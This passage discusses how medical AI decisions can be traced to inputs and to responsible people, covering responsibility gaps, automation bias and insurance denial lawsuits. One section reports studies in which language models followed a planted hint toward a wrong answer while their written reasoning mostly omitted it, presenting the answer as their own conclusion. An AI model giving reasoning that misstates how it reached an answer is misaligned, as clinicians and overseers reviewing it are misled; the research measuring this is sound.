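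A well-known pneumonia model is a harder case for the view that testing and good records are enough. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Its predictions were accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the network to decide who could go home, it might have sent away the people who most needed help. Accuracy tests on past patients wouldn't have revealed this, and neither would a log of one patient's inputs, but a doctor reading a simple model could have spotted the problem before anyone was harmed. Defenders of validation reply that the fault lay in using a prediction for a purpose nobody had tested. They are right, but seeing how a model treats asthma makes it easier to notice that the purpose is wrong.

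Explanation may also matter to the patient's consent. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2020) that if AI systems surpass doctors, doctors will have a professional obligation to follow them, even if nobody understands how they reach their conclusions. Gerdes retells their example of an accurate but opaque system that ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can't tell the patient why, so they can't weigh the recommendation together, and on this account the patient can't give informed consent.

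Gerdes proposes combining thorough testing with an explanation that is incomplete but clinically useful. This is attractive in practice, and Gerdes cites a Danish survey in which the public ranked explainability second only to doctors remaining responsible for treatment. But the explanation would come from a separate model that only approximates the original. If the explanation is wrong in this patient's case, the patient will have agreed to major surgery for reasons that had nothing to do with the recommendation.

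Some of what the patient needs doesn't depend on explaining the model. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, whose proposal Gerdes discusses, want patients to have a right to contest AI diagnoses and to be told which health data the system used, its risk of bias, its accuracy and its role in the decision. Gerdes doubts that many patients could use all this, but a patient can often tell when a list of their own illnesses is wrong. The doctor can also discuss what each treatment would mean for the patient. Durán and Jongsma give the example of premature babies at risk of a dangerous infection. Given the same reliable warning, some doctors would start antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both would say they were putting safety first. Explaining the warning wouldn't settle their disagreement.

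Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody chose to build it for a purpose and judged it good enough. Kroll says developers should disclose those choices, their assumptions and their reasons for thinking the system adequate, which would provide some of the benefits of explanation without explaining every output. An explanation of a single output can be a "just-so" story that lends false credibility to a bad model. For the pneumonia model, a note that it predicted deaths among patients who had received the usual care would have warned a hospital against using it to send people home. The note would not show what happened to a particular patient, so the hospital would also need its own log.

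Tracing a decision to its inputs therefore doesn't require an explanation of the output. An explanation can still be valuable for finding a flaw early or helping a patient choose. The case for reliability isn't an argument against recording the inputs, and Véliz and colleagues' factory example is a good reason to record them.

### What a model's written reasoning is worth as a record

Language models can write out the steps that supposedly led to their answer, known as a chain of thought. Storing this text may be an easy way for a hospital to record an explanation, but it works only if the text is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons produced the answer. Even sound medical reasoning is unfaithful if the model reached its answer in some other way.

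*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave an answer and its reasoning. The researchers then asked each question again, each time blanking out the material in it for one reasoning step. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. Bolla and colleagues similarly removed clinical concepts that their six models cited as reasons, and 23% of the removals changed the answer. In one question about a newborn, GPT-4o-mini cited both the baby's facial features and a heart defect. Its answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect but not when they removed the facial features.

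A stated reason can be real even if removing it doesn't change the answer, so these results don't show that 77% or 90% of the stated reasons were false. If a patient has five signs of pneumonia, a good doctor will make the same diagnosis with any one of them missing, even though all five were reasons for it. This may also explain why removing a cited concept changed the answer 21% of the time when the models were right and 40% of the time when they were wrong. Correct answers are more common on easy questions, which may have more redundant clues. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures how sensitive an answer is to a change in the question, and doesn't reveal what happens inside the model.

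They also found that the reasons varied between runs. On average, the lists of concepts from two runs of the same model on the same question overlapped by only 3% to 14%. Differences in wording may explain some of this, since the full explanations were much more alike. Still, a hospital that lost the original reasoning couldn't rely on rerunning the model to recreate it, even if the model gave the same answer again.

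Afolabi and colleagues found clearer evidence by adding a hint to each question, a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasoning, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. In a hospital, the hint might be a diagnosis in a doctor's question or a referral letter. The written reasoning might then present the diagnosis as the model's own conclusion from the symptoms. A log of the full input would contain the hint, so a reviewer could see that the model and the doctor had not reached the diagnosis independently.

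Models differ widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models that write out extended reasoning before they answer, using 498 general-knowledge and science questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the models. Earlier research had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, which Young tested again. Training method mattered more than model size. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

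Young also compared the models' working with the final answers users normally read. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in the working in about 87.5% of cases, but in the final answers in only 28.6%. A hospital that stores only the final answers may therefore lose the more informative text.

Medical evaluations often don't test whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring methods, notes that a checklist can verify what a model stated but not why. A panel of doctors could give an explanation full marks for accuracy and completeness even if it played no part in producing the answer. The review found no clinical research that compared a model's stated reasoning with its internal processing.

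A record of what the software did is usually better evidence. Some experimental AI systems in pathology choose which parts of a tissue slide to magnify. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic systems in computational pathology* that these intermediate steps may be easier to inspect, but don't guarantee a faithful account of how the system reached its conclusion. A log could show that the software never magnified the area with the tumour, but it wouldn't explain why the software missed a tumour in an area it did magnify.

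The model's written reasoning is still worth keeping. If it includes the wrong blood result, a reviewer knows to check whether the model received the wrong data. If a doctor read the reasoning before deciding, it was part of what the software displayed, so the definition of tracing to inputs covers it. If the screen in the invented case had shown "Low risk: lactate normal" beside the score, that text might not accurately describe how the model produced the score, but it could have persuaded the consultant not to order another test.

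## Tracing a decision to the people responsible

Suppose the hospital in the invented case has recovered all the inputs and knows why the score was low. The family still wants to know who should answer for what happened. They might mean who caused the harm, who was responsible for it, who has to explain it or who has to pay, and these can be different people.

### Causing, being responsible, being accountable and being liable

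Under the usual test, a person causes a harm if it would not have happened without something they did or failed to do. Many people in the invented case may have caused the harm in this sense. The doctors on the day shift ordered no new blood test, the junior doctor called the patient stable, the consultant signed the plan, and somebody chose a screen that did not show how old the data was. But if the patient would have collapsed under any treatment, nobody's decision caused the collapse, even if some of the decisions were careless.

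*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the standard view that people are morally responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The nurse who took the early sample contributed to the low score, but had no reason to expect that the model would later misread the result. The junior doctor knew about the breathlessness and still reported that the patient was stable, so is at least partly responsible for what the consultant believed.

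Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it. People can have this obligation without being responsible for the harm. The consultant has to account for the care given that night, including the junior doctor's examination, even if an inquiry concludes that the consultant did nothing wrong. Conversely, an engineer at the company who noticed the flaw and told nobody would be partly responsible, but might never have to explain anything to the hospital or the family.

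Legal liability means the law can make someone pay compensation or accept a penalty. In some countries, it can fall on an employer or manufacturer that did nothing blameworthy, so a court's ruling doesn't settle who is morally responsible.

### Who can demand an account

Writers on medical AI use the word "accountability" loosely. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025), Bagave, Westberg and colleagues found papers that presented blockchain, data-sharing arrangements and privacy-preserving training methods as contributions to accountability. Some of the confusion comes from language. According to Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), French, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent of the word and do not clearly separate it from "responsibility".

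Bovens, who studies public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a manager, or a body, such as a court or a professional association. The consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a damaged reputation. They must be possible, even if they don't follow in every case, because otherwise the actor is only offering information.

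The consultant's appearance before a hospital inquiry would meet this definition. The inquiry can ask why the breathlessness didn't matter, reject the answer and recommend retraining. A published company report on its model's accuracy would be useful transparency but not accountability, because no particular forum can question the company about it. The family can question the doctors but can't discipline them. They can still be a forum under Bovens's definition if their complaint can lead another body to act. Many ombudsmen can likewise expose a failure but must rely on others to enforce a remedy.

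Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, applies Bovens's definition to public decisions that people make with algorithms, and concludes that the actors are still the humans who supply, adopt and use the software, not the model itself. Busuioc also argues that a forum has to examine both how the algorithm arrived at its output and what part the output played in the human decision. In the invented case, the company could explain why the score was low, but only the doctors could say how much they relied on it.

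For medical AI, the main weakness may be the lack of a suitable forum. Bagave and colleagues distinguish the patient, the "principal" who hands over power to others, from the institutions that can question and punish those others. Hospitals, AI companies and organisations that supply data each answer to different institutions, and no single institution oversees the whole chain. The hospital can discipline the two doctors, and a medical device regulator may be able to act against the company. An inquiry that can question only the doctors will tend to explain what happened by what they did.

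Doctors also explain their actions throughout the day, long before any inquiry. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022), which draws on observations of breast screening and of team meetings about cancer treatment, distinguishes formal accounts, such as minutes, from "situated" accounts, which people fit to the listener and the moment. The junior doctor's report to the consultant was a situated account. The listener can ask for more detail, so the consultant could have asked whether anything had changed since the afternoon. But situated accounts usually leave no record, which makes the decision harder to trace.

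Even written notes depend on who the writer expected to read them. Procter and colleagues recall the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's study of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s, which found that most patient files lacked seemingly important information. The files were poor statistical records, but for colleagues who knew how the clinic worked, they were adequate records of what the clinic and the patient owed each other. An outside investigator who reads "stable, low risk" in a chart may similarly miss what the ward's own staff would have understood by it.

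### The argument for a responsibility gap

So far, the difficulty has been finding the responsible people and making them answer. There may also be cases in which nobody is responsible. The best-known argument for this is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
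2. Nobody who makes or operates a learning machine can predict or control its behaviour well enough.
3. So when such a machine does harm, it may be unfair to blame anyone.

Matthias supports the first premise with examples of ordinary products. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everybody knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. A product's operating instructions in effect transfer control from the maker to the user by telling the user what to expect.

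The second premise is that this transfer fails when a machine learns. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. Nobody can do that with a neural network, so its makers can only test it and observe what it does. If it also goes on learning after the sale, its behaviour depends partly on surroundings its makers never saw. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve, so the maker can't simply remove them.

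One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for cancer cells in lung biopsies. Its designers did what they could and chose the less dangerous kind of error. They made the program very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. Matthias considers having a human expert check each diagnosis, but rejects this because the program was meant for places with no expert and would be unnecessary if one were always available.

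That last point holds less well now. Hospitals buy a lot of AI for doctors who can do the task themselves, because it may save time or catch what they miss. The point applies better to services like Utah's prescription renewals.

### Does anyone keep enough control?

The most direct way to deny the second premise is to say that people remain in control because they decide whether to use the system and what to do with its output. *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine* (Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, 2025) sets out this view for diagnosis. On this view, the physician weighs the software's result as one consideration among several and then decides, so the whole moral responsibility seems to belong to the physician.

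They then give two reasons to doubt it, one about knowledge and one about control. Two doctors who disagree can ask each other for reasons, but a doctor who disagrees with an opaque program can't have that discussion in the same way, even if another tool produces an explanation of the result. Doctors also don't control how the training data is collected, and a mistake there can distort a diagnosis even when the doctor took proper care and had good grounds to rely on the product. In the invented case, the consultant controlled the plan but not the missing age of the data. Making the final decision gives a doctor some control, though less than the simple version of the denial assumes.

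The company and the hospital had other kinds of control. The company chose the training data and the tests, and the hospital chose to install the model and could switch it off. This fits Busuioc's view that responsibility lies with providers, adopters and users. But Busuioc argues this partly on the grounds that algorithms aren't conscious, which rules out blaming the algorithm but doesn't show that any of the humans did something wrong.

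Thompson, writing about large organisations rather than AI, argues that ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives are not excused for a subordinate's mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they didn't foresee that particular one. By this standard, the company had to ask whether its model might misread gaps in testing, but it didn't have to predict one patient's score at ten in the evening. That question is reasonable to ask about hospital data and easy to test.

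Matthias anticipates part of this reply, arguing that statistical knowledge isn't enough. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about the lift you are waiting for. That is true, but a maker who knows the error rate can still decide whether to sell the product and what to warn buyers about. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but calls this a different point, though it may be the main one for the family in the invented case.

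The argument is therefore weaker for a model that stays fixed after its release, because people can test the version that the hospital uses. If the model changes during use, earlier tests may no longer describe its behaviour, so the argument is stronger. Even a fixed model could have a flaw so unusual that no reasonable test would have found it. If everyone had also acted sensibly given what they knew, there would be a real gap in responsibility.

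Some philosophers accept that such gaps exist but deny that they matter much. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a version of this view by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society tolerates this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would tolerate the same from AI, provided that it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people dispute what reasonable care means for AI, whereas engineers know what it means for a bridge. This seems right for the invented case, where people could easily disagree about whether a careful hospital would have tested the model with old blood results before switching it on.

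Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think Matthias described only one of four gaps, the one in culpability, or blame. The second is in moral accountability, the everyday duty to give reasons to one another, as when a doctor can't explain an AI-supported diagnosis to a patient. The third, in public accountability, arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency. The fourth, in active responsibility, arises when engineers or users don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or aren't able or motivated to fulfil it. A hospital might close one gap and leave the others open. For example, it could satisfy a demand for blame by dismissing the consultant but still have nobody whose job was to check the model.

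### Many hands, and where the blame goes

Responsibility was hard to assign long before machine learning. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s, since teams build most software. She also described other obstacles to assigning responsibility, such as the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. Ammeling and colleagues use the phrase "many hands and many things" for medical AI, where developers join the doctors and nurses who already share a patient's care.

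Thompson thinks investigators stop looking for responsible individuals too soon because they accept poor excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." The consultant might say that any colleague would have signed the plan on that evidence. But if that excuses the consultant, it excuses every colleague too, and nobody could be responsible. Another is "I had no choice", which usually means the person disliked the options. A consultant with twelve other patients may not have had half an hour to spend at the bedside, but could perhaps have ordered a blood test.

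Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. An investigator may be able to say who skipped a safety check before an oil spill, even if it is impossible to say who was responsible for "the environmental harm". But even after each person has been assigned a fair share of the responsibility, the total may look small beside the harm. Several minor lapses, none deserving more than a reprimand, might together cause a patient's death.

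When responsibility is this spread out, blame often goes to whoever is closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it. The consultant could easily end up in this position, having signed the plan, while the names of the people who designed the screen are probably nowhere in the hospital's records. An audit trail could make this worse if it lists only the people who logged in, because every trace would then end with a clinician.

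Agency laundering shifts blame from people to the machine. Tsamados and colleagues take the idea from Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, who consider it wrong whether or not anyone intended the original conduct. Their example is Facebook, which offered advertisers an antisemitic category of more than 2,200 users. When ProPublica journalists exposed this, the company said that algorithms had created such categories from what users typed, and that it had never intended this use. But Facebook had built the system and approved the journalists' test advertisement.

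In the invented case, the hospital could do either, by pointing to the consultant's signature or by telling the family that the computer had rated the patient as low risk. The consultant could launder a decision too, by blaming the score for a plan that came from a wish to avoid adding another difficult admission to the list for urgent tests. To tell these situations apart, an investigator would need to know what the consultant could see and had time to check, and who bought the model, chose its settings and designed its display.

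### Who should be at the end of the trace

*Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI* (Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers and sorted about a third of them under transparency and explainability but only 16% under responsibility and accountability. The sorting relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it is a rough guide. The review proposes spreading responsibility across clinicians, institutions and regulators, both before and after harm occurs. Other proposals are more specific about whom a decision should be traced to.

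The simplest approach is to make the clinician solely responsible. Patients would know whom to ask, and the clinician is often the last person able to prevent the harm. The hospital would have to record little more than the plan and the signature, although a signature doesn't show how much thought the clinician gave the plan. But under this rule, clinicians would be blamed even for failures they had little control over. The company and the hospital would also have less reason to look for flaws, since someone else would take the blame.

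Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in 2018, as part of a theory of "meaningful human control". Under their tracing condition, a system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The consultant would fail this test if nobody had explained how the model treats old results. A specialist whom the hospital had trained to run the model might pass. If nobody passes, the test shows that the hospital should not have been using the model in that way, but not who is to blame. It is therefore more useful for checking a system before installation than for assigning blame afterwards.

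Floridi's default rule, by contrast, holds everyone who helped cause the outcome responsible until something excuses them. It borrows from strict liability, a legal rule under which people can be liable without being at fault, and from the way a network can pass information about an error back through its parts so that each can adjust. The trace would have to be very long, and might include the day-shift doctors and even the nurse, who would all need a record that excuses them. This could find faults that a narrower inquiry would miss, but staff who are held responsible for a death by default might start writing notes mainly to protect themselves.

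Bagave and colleagues want clinicians and AI developers to be jointly accountable for the decision itself, while each group still answers separately for its own product and working methods. They argue that a clinician using an opaque model lacks some of the knowledge and control that sole accountability would require, and that sharing accountability would encourage the two groups to communicate instead of looking for scapegoats. They haven't tested the framework in practice. The framework is also incomplete under Bovens's definition, because joint accountability needs a forum that can question both groups, and they report that no body oversees the whole chain. Without one, each group could continue to blame the other.

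Thompson proposes "prospective design responsibility", in which an organisation appoints named people in advance to monitor how it works and correct or report defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the task. They need independence and detailed knowledge, which can conflict because the people who know most about a system often depend on those who run it. In a hospital, the role might go to a doctor with protected time and the authority to switch a model off.

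| Proposal | What someone would have to record | Whom it would name in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Sole responsibility of the clinician | The plan, its time and the signature | The consultant |
| Tracing condition | Who understood the model's limits and knew they might have to answer for its effects | A trained specialist at the hospital or company, or nobody |
| Floridi's default responsibility | Everyone who contributed, and any reason to excuse them | The company, the hospital, both doctors and possibly other staff, until something excuses them |
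| Joint accountability (Bagave and colleagues) | The doctors' reasons, and the developers' account of the model and its output | The doctors and the company's developers together |
| Prospective design responsibility (Thompson) | Who had to monitor the model, what they found and what they changed | The person in charge of monitoring, if the hospital had appointed one |

None of these proposals works well alone. The most promising approach is probably to follow Thompson's advice and divide the outcome before dividing the blame. The doctors can answer for how they responded to the breathlessness. Whoever approved the screen can answer for why it didn't show the age of the data, and the company for failing to test how its model treats old results. The hospital's managers can answer for whether anyone was monitoring the model. The trace then leads to several people, each with a specific question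 to answer. It doesn't give a court percentages of blame, and it could still leave some harm that nobody had a duty to prevent. But it would make it harder to use the consultant's signature as a reason to hold the consultant responsible for everyone else's choices.

### What clinicians say

Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) report in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* that there is relatively little research on how healthcare staff see this. They spoke to 40 people at a single NHS trust in the West Midlands of England, 25 in individual interviews and 15 in focus groups. Most were clinicians, including doctors, nurses and laboratory scientists, and the rest were AI developers and administrators.

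Of the 40 people in the sample, 28 (70%) thought that clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patients' outcomes, and 23 (57.5%) thought that accountability should be partly shared with developers or the institution. At least 11 people must have held both views, which are compatible because someone can have the main responsibility without having all of it. The figures aren't broken down by group, so they don't show how many of the clinicians would accept primary responsibility themselves.

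In the interviews, some doctors seemed to expect to take the blame for failures involving AI. One doctor pointed out that doctors sign the treatment orders, and asked how much of the blame for bad advice would fall on the developers. A junior doctor who used AI to read chest X-rays worried that if it recommended an unnecessary invasive test, "patients might blame me, not the system". Developers were uncertain too. One asked whether software misjudging how urgently a patient needed care would count as a user error or a fault in the algorithm, and wanted an agreed procedure for reporting such incidents.

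Nouis and colleagues don't claim that their results apply elsewhere. Eighteen of the 58 people they invited did not take part, and junior staff may have spoken less freely in groups that included their seniors. About a third of the participants also had operational tools in mind, such as software for managing beds, whose mistakes affect patients less directly. The study included no patients, so it can't show whether they would blame the doctor.

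One administrator described a system that comes close to tracing both the clinician's and the AI's part in a shared decision. Staff log every AI recommendation and whether a clinician followed or overrode it, and if errors recur, they investigate both the algorithm and the people using it. But clinicians at the trust were concerned that the AI's audit logs weren't part of the Serious Incident Framework, the trust's process for examining serious failures of care. The people questioning a doctor after a death might therefore never see the records that could show what the software had contributed.

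## What a clinician's approval shows

At the NHS trust that Nouis and colleagues studied, staff log whether a clinician followed or overrode each AI recommendation. Each entry records an approval, which here means a named person accepting, changing or rejecting an AI output. The consultant's signature in the invented case is a vaguer approval, because it covers a whole plan that was based only partly on the score. Both records show that somebody using a particular login clicked a button at a particular time. Such records usually leave out the facts needed to judge whether that person should answer for the decision.

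### When an approval makes someone answerable

An approval makes a clinician answerable for a decision if they saw the AI's output, had the information, time and skill to judge it, and were free to refuse it. Responsibility usually requires knowledge and control, and these conditions apply that test to an approval.

Suppose a doctor signs 40 AI-drafted visit notes at the end of a clinic without opening any of them, and one omits a patient's penicillin allergy. An investigator can't infer from the signature what the doctor thought of that note, because the doctor never saw it. By Thompson's standard, negligent ignorance is still no excuse, and a doctor who had a free hour to read the notes but went home was negligent. But that doctor must answer for signing without reading, which is a different failing from misjudging a note after reading it.

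Suppose instead that the doctor opened all 40 notes, but the hospital had booked patients so tightly that only ten minutes remained to review them. Fifteen seconds per note is too short to compare it with a 20-minute conversation. If the software has deleted the recording, the doctor can only check the note against memory. A trainee who signs for a specialist may also lack the skill to notice what is missing. In these cases, much of the responsibility moves to whoever set the timetable or assigned the task, although the doctor could perhaps have complained.

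Some doctors are freer than others to refuse an AI's output. A doctor who notices that an allergy is missing and can type it in is free. A doctor whose manager counts every correction as lost productivity is less free, and one who risks dismissal may hardly be free at all. This last doctor's signature shows that they knew about the output, but not that they agreed with it.

*Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies the time condition to products. If no clinician could assess all the factors behind a recommendation in a reasonable time, the paper calls the result "decision substitution", even if the company sells the software as decision support. This seems too strict, since a surgeon can sensibly rely on a radiologist's report without retracing it. A more plausible, weaker requirement is that the clinician has some independent way to notice that the output is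 wrong. The consultant in the invented case had one, because the junior doctor had found the patient more breathless.

### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

A doctor can meet all these conditions on paper and still give the machine's answer too much weight. Researchers measure this automation bias by knowingly giving clinicians wrong advice.

One of the largest effects comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers,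 the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the rates don't carry over directly to hospitals. But frequent errors should have made the readers more suspicious, and many still followed the suggestions.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors and scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since some physicians never consulted ChatGPT, the comparison probably understates the effect of the errors on those who did.

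In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Warnings can help, but the difference in scores doesn't show how many of the errors either group caught.

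Withholding doubtful AI advice can lead clinicians to undertreat patients. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions made them less accurate than they were alone, and they overtreated and undertreated more patients. When the software withheld the wrong predictions, their accuracy partly recovered, to 55%, but they more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. Some may have taken the lack of a prediction as reassurance. Undertreatment didn't increase in this way among clinicians with previous experience of AI.

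Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's article on the study's publication in August 2026, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports that explanations written by a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, but they deferred to it more if they saw its answer before forming their own view.

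In breast screening, doctors may be more sceptical of AI than of each other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers' decisions when the first reader was an AI and when it was a human. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. Overall, final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms.

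Study design may explain much of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker bias or none. That is a good reason not to apply the mammography figures to every doctor, but experiments may also understate bias in practice because volunteers don't face the time pressure of a busy clinic.

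Drafts create another difficulty because a clinician can accept one with a click but needs more effort to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct wrong ones if correction took extra effort. The participants weren't clinicians, and a doctor has stronger reasons to get a patient's note right. But an omission from a visit note is harder to spot than a wrong label because nothing on the page draws attention to it.

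### Why a high approval rate proves little

Hospitals may cite how often clinicians agree with an AI system as evidence that the system works or that people are supervising it. The agreement rate alone can't establish either, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and a clinician accepts 97% of the outputs and rejects the other 30. Even if all 30 rejected outputs were wrong, the clinician still accepted 20 errors, and the number could be as high as 50 if the rejected outputs were all correct.

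| Which outputs the clinician rejected | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| A random 30 | 1.5 on average | 48.5 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Only correct ones | 0 | 50 | 30 |

In the best case, the clinician misses 40% of the errors, yet 98% of the accepted outputs are correct. A hospital could truthfully publish the 98% figure and still mislead readers about how well clinicians catch errors.

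If clinicians accept a larger share of outputs than the share that is correct, they must have accepted some errors. If 950 of 1,000 outputs are correct, for example, an acceptance rate above 95% means that some errors got through. A lower rate doesn't show that clinicians caught the errors. A clinician who accepts 90% rejects 100 outputs and could still miss all 50 errors. To find out, the hospital has to learn which outputs were wrong, either from what happened to the patients or from a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first decision.

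### Insurance reviews

American health insurers often decide whether care is medically necessary before they pay for it, and a doctor may have to approve a refusal. Two lawsuits concern the use of software to prepare those refusals.

Patients insured by Cigna are suing over an automated system called PxDx, which they allege let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at an average of about one a second (HEALTH CARE un-covered, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). Nobody could have read the patients' files at that speed. If the allegation is true, the approvals fail the first condition, even though a doctor signed them. Cigna is fighting the case. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October the patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million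 people.

Batch approval can be reasonable. If an insurer's policy doesn't cover a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor could study that rule carefully once and let software apply it. The doctor would be answerable for the rule, and signing each refusal would add nothing. Batch approval becomes deceptive if the insurer presents each signature as a medical review of the individual patient.

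In the UnitedHealth case, staff may not have been free to disagree with the algorithm. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before an algorithm determined that he was done, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built it, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction, which is less than five hours on a predicted stay of 20 days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so an employee could read the whole file, disagree with the prediction and still have good reason to go along with it.

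The widely quoted "90% error rate" of nH Predict is less well supported. The plaintiffs say that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The patients with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal, so we can't infer from these appeals how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. But with so few appeals, an insurer could get a great many decisions wrong without its appeal records revealing it.

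UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed part of the case but let the plaintiffs pursue claims that the company had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith. In March 2026, another judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how it built the tool, whether it meant the tool to replace doctors, and who sat on its AI review board. By October, the court had not decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action, and nobody had proved the allegations at trial. The disclosure order covers much more than the names on the denials because much of what the plaintiffs want to know concerns the people who designed the system.

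### Records that could separate judgement from routine assent

Besides the approval click, a hospital could record the clinician's own view before the AI's answer appears. This is probably the most useful addition, since Xu and colleagues found that seeing the answer first increased deference. If a radiologist writes "normal", sees the software's mark and then orders a biopsy, the record shows what the software changed. But a doctor in a hurry can enter "normal" as a placeholder, and a doctor who switches to the AI's answer may have good reason to. The first view may also not be independent. In the invented case, the junior doctor told the consultant that the patient was at low risk, so the score could have influenced the consultant before it appeared on screen.

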